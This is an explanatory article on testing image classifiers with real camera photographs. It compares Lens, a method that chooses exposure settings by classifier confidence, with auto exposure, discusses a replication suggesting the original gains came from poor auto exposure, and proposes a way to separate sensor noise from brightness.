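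| Fine-tuning pictures | Original test pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Originals with digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half camera photographs, with digital changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digitally altered images raised accuracy by 6 points on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C but not on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera photographs added 6 points on ImageNet-ES and less than 1 on ImageNet-C. The training and test photographs came from the same camera and screen, so the gain on ImageNet-ES might be smaller with other equipment.

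Digital changes may help more than fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures suggests. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained throughout with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% accuracy over the 27 settings, 11 points above the ordinary version. It had also trained on a larger collection of pictures, which may account for some of the gain.

Real photographs take a long time to collect, so Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, train a network for each camera condition to make ordinary pictures look like ImageNet-ES photographs. Each network needs only a small set of real photographs as examples, and these don't have to show the same scenes as the ordinary pictures.

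Synthetic corruptions can also help a tester decide which pictures to photograph. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on both the screen photographs and the prints. For each classifier, they took the original pictures it labelled correctly and made 18 corrupted copies of each, using nine types of corruption at two severities. They counted a picture as risky if the classifier gave the correct label a low average probability on those copies.

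Under mild camera conditions, where average accuracy was at least 40%, the fifth of the pictures with the highest risk scores included 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those on prints. The fifth with the lowest confidence on the original pictures included 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would include 20%. The scores lost most of their predictive value when Wei and colleagues swapped them between pictures of the same class, so they reflect differences between individual pictures as well as between classes. Under the harshest conditions for prints, where average accuracy was below 20%, the scores predicted failures hardly better than chance.

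### Letting the classifier choose the exposure

The printed pictures were meant to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting to suit the classifier. Lens photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

chosen setting = the setting s that maximises [largest label probability for the photograph at s]

If the top probabilities at three settings are 0.45, 0.92 and 0.60, Lens keeps the second photograph and reports its label. The method doesn't need retraining or correct labels, but it fails when the classifier gives a wrong label high probability.

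*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* compares Lens with several other ways of choosing the setting. The table averages the 12 classifiers.

| Choice of setting | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting, the best for both collections together | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and classifier | 95.4% | 77.3% |

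Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both collections, but it beat the fixed setting by only 1.5 points on prints. Its lead over the fixed setting was larger on screen photographs, but that setting had to work for both glowing screens and dim prints. In the 2024 study, the best setting for screens alone beat Lens by 0.9 to 4.2 points for all 11 classifiers that appear in both studies.

Choosing a fixed setting this way requires correct labels, which Lens doesn't need. But someone installing a camera could try a few settings on labelled examples and keep the best. The advantage of Lens therefore seems to come more from how badly auto exposure did in these tests than from adapting to each picture.

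The last row of the table is an upper limit that no real method is likely to reach. A picture counts as correct if the classifier gets it right at any of the 27 settings, even by luck. A classifier with an independent 10% chance of being right at each setting would score 94%. Real errors at different settings are related, so luck raises the score less than in this example, but it may help explain why the score for screen photographs is higher than the 90.7% on the original pictures. As in a search for the worst setting, measuring accuracy on new photographs taken at the chosen settings would give a fairer estimate.

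The published speed of Lens is also optimistic. The study gives a capture time of 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 with the shortest shutter times. These figures match the sum of the shutter times alone (nine exposures each of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second add up to 2.41 seconds), so they include no time for changing settings or saving pictures.

Using only short exposures worked well for screens but not for prints. With the 18 fastest settings, EfficientNet-B0 scored 78.6% on screen photographs, slightly more than with all 27. On prints, its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, and to less than 5% with only the nine settings at 1/1000 of a second.

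*Resource-Adaptivity Beyond the Model* reports that adaptive camera settings often improved accuracy more than giving the classifier more computing power, through either a larger model or higher numerical precision.

### Voting over several photographs

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026; results first appeared in December 2025) applied camera control to CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a teapot". CLIP scored 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints under auto exposure, and 82.5% and 61.1% with Lens.

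They also developed a method that uses several photographs of each scene. It works in four steps:

1. Photograph the scene at all 27 settings and make 64 versions of each photograph by cropping and flipping it.
2. Compare the first layers' response to each photograph with their typical response to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and keep the five photographs that come closest.
3. Of the 320 versions of these five, keep the 3% with the most certain predictions.
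4. Let the remaining versions vote on the label.

The second step avoids choosing photographs by confidence alone. Im and colleagues found that many of the wrongly labelled photographs Lens had chosen produced unusual responses in the network, even though it was confident about them.

The new method scored 87.9% on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints. It uses a version of CLIP with additional training, which scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, so the gain over Lens on the same model is about 3 points. Most of that gain came from voting. Letting Lens's confidence rule pick five photographs instead of one, with the same voting procedure, raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.0% on screen photographs and from 65.1% to 66.8% on prints. Replacing the confidence rule with the new one added less than 1 point.

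By contrast, changing the brightness and colours of auto-exposure photographs with software left accuracy almost unchanged on the prints and usually lowered it on the screen photographs.

### Rebuilding the printed-picture test

All these gains over auto exposure depend on how well auto exposure performs. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* by rebuilding the test with prints. They photographed 20 of the 1,000 pictures, chosen at random, at the same 27 manual settings and on auto exposure, under five levels of light. They tested 12 model configurations covering the 11 classifiers used in the Lens study.

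The original study does not fully explain how large the printed pictures were. The released image files are usually less than 310 pixels wide, while the camera's full frame is 6,240 pixels wide. Yuan and colleagues therefore built four set-ups, and the picture filled more of the frame in the last three than in the first. A typical 500-pixel picture was 2.1 centimetres wide in the first two set-ups and 13 centimetres wide in the other two.

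The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 configurations. The share of the frame is for one typical picture.

| Set-up | Share of frame | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released data, same 20 pictures | 0.2% | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% | 74.58% |
| Small print | 0.3% | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2% | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% | 81.33% |
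| Large print | 10% | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% | 94.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 70% | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% | 95.75% |

Lens beat auto exposure by more than 20 points on the released photographs, but auto exposure was slightly ahead in all four rebuilt set-ups. At the same zoom, auto exposure scored 32 points higher with large prints than with small ones.

The small-print set-up is the closest to the original. In it, Lens, the best fixed setting and the best setting for each picture all scored within 5 points of their results on the released data, but auto exposure scored 25 points higher. This suggests the original camera's auto exposure was working badly and Lens was compensating for it.

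Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original study's released auto-exposure photographs often look dark and blurred. One explanation they suggest is that the camera measured light across the whole frame, which was mostly white plastic, and therefore underexposed the picture in the middle. But their own small prints were also surrounded by white, and auto exposure worked much better on those. If metering is the cause, the original study's Canon and the new study's Sony must have metered the scene differently. Print quality, focus and lighting also differed, and finding the cause would require the original uncropped photographs and their exposure data.

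In the new study, each configuration labelled only 20 pictures under five levels of light, so one error changes its Lens score by 1 point. Auto exposure's leads of 0.6 to 1.6 points are effectively ties. Having twelve configurations doesn't make up for the small number of pictures, because they were all tested on the same ones. Lens's 20-point lead on the released data is much too large to dismiss in the same way, and it also appears in the full set of 1,000 pictures. There is therefore good evidence that the advantage depends on the set-up, but only weak evidence about which method is better in other set-ups.

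The effect also varied between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Lens raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, the smallest model, by 2 to 9 points in all four rebuilt set-ups. With the small print zoomed in, it lowered the accuracy of one DINOv2 model from 93% to 79%. A classifier that already does well on auto exposure has little room to improve with a different photograph, and can do worse if it is confident about a bad one.

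The Lens study reported that EfficientNet-B3 with Lens beat OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure by 7 points, even though OpenCLIP-h has about 50 times as many parameters. In the rebuilt small-print set-up, OpenCLIP-h won the same comparison, 81% to 44%.

Yuan and colleagues then replaced the prints with four real objects: scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog. They photographed each object under three kinds of lighting, including backlighting, at 288 manual settings. Auto exposure averaged 62.5% accuracy and Lens 51.4%. Each configuration labelled only 12 object-and-lighting combinations, so the gap is little more than one error per configuration. The large number of settings may also have lowered Lens's accuracy, because each additional photograph is another chance for a confident mistake.

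Choosing the setting could still be worthwhile. In the rebuilt set-ups, the best setting for each picture beat auto exposure by 8 to 25 points, although lucky guesses inflate this margin. Confidence does not seem to be a reliable way to find those settings. The Lens researchers have apparently not published a reply to the new study.

### Separating noise from brightness

These accuracy figures combine the effects of sensor noise and brightness, because raising the ISO setting with the shutter time and aperture fixed also brightens the picture. Simulated low-light tests usually keep the brightness constant.

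The next table compares the two designs for one pixel, counting only shot noise and assuming that a white pixel holds 16,000 electrons at ISO 250, and therefore 2,000 at ISO 2000 and 250 at ISO 16000.

| ISO | Fixed light: electrons | Brightness | SNR | Constant brightness: electrons | Brightness | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 320 | 0.02 | 18 | 2,560 | 0.16 | 51 |
| 2000 | 320 | 0.16 | 18 | 320 | 0.16 | 18 |
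| 16000 | 320 | 1 (clipped) | – | 40 | 0.16 | 6 |

If the amount of light reaching the sensor is fixed, a classifier might fail at ISO 250 because the picture is too dark, succeed at ISO 2000, and fail again at ISO 16000 because the picture is white. Its accuracy would change even though the SNR stays the same until pixels clip. If the light is reduced as ISO rises to keep brightness constant, the SNR falls by a factor of eight over this range, and a loss of accuracy is much more likely to come from noise.

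A tester could keep the image brightness constant by dimming the lamp by a factor of eight each time the ISO setting goes up by a factor of eight. The shutter time and aperture stay the same, so motion blur and lens blur don't change. The lamp must keep its colour as it dims, and the room must be dark enough that other light is negligible.

As a second check, the tester takes 16 raw photographs at the same setting, averages them, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the average with its accuracy on the single photographs, after identical processing. Averaging cuts random noise to a quarter but barely changes the brightness, so the difference in accuracy measures how much this noise harms the classifier. Fixed patterns and colour bias remain in the average, so the tester would have to measure them separately.

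The existing collections allow a rough version of the constant-brightness test. A photograph at ISO 16000, 1/1000 of a second and f/5 should be only about 17% darker than one at ISO 250, 1/4 of a second and f/9. It was taken with 1/77 of the light, however, so its SNR from shot noise is about nine times lower. Since the prints don't move, the longer shutter time should add no motion blur.

Comparing ISO 250 with ISO 16000 could help explain why EfficientNet-B0 failed on prints photographed at 1/1000 of a second. If it recognises the pictures only at ISO 250, noise is the likely cause. If it fails at both settings, the photographs are probably too dark.
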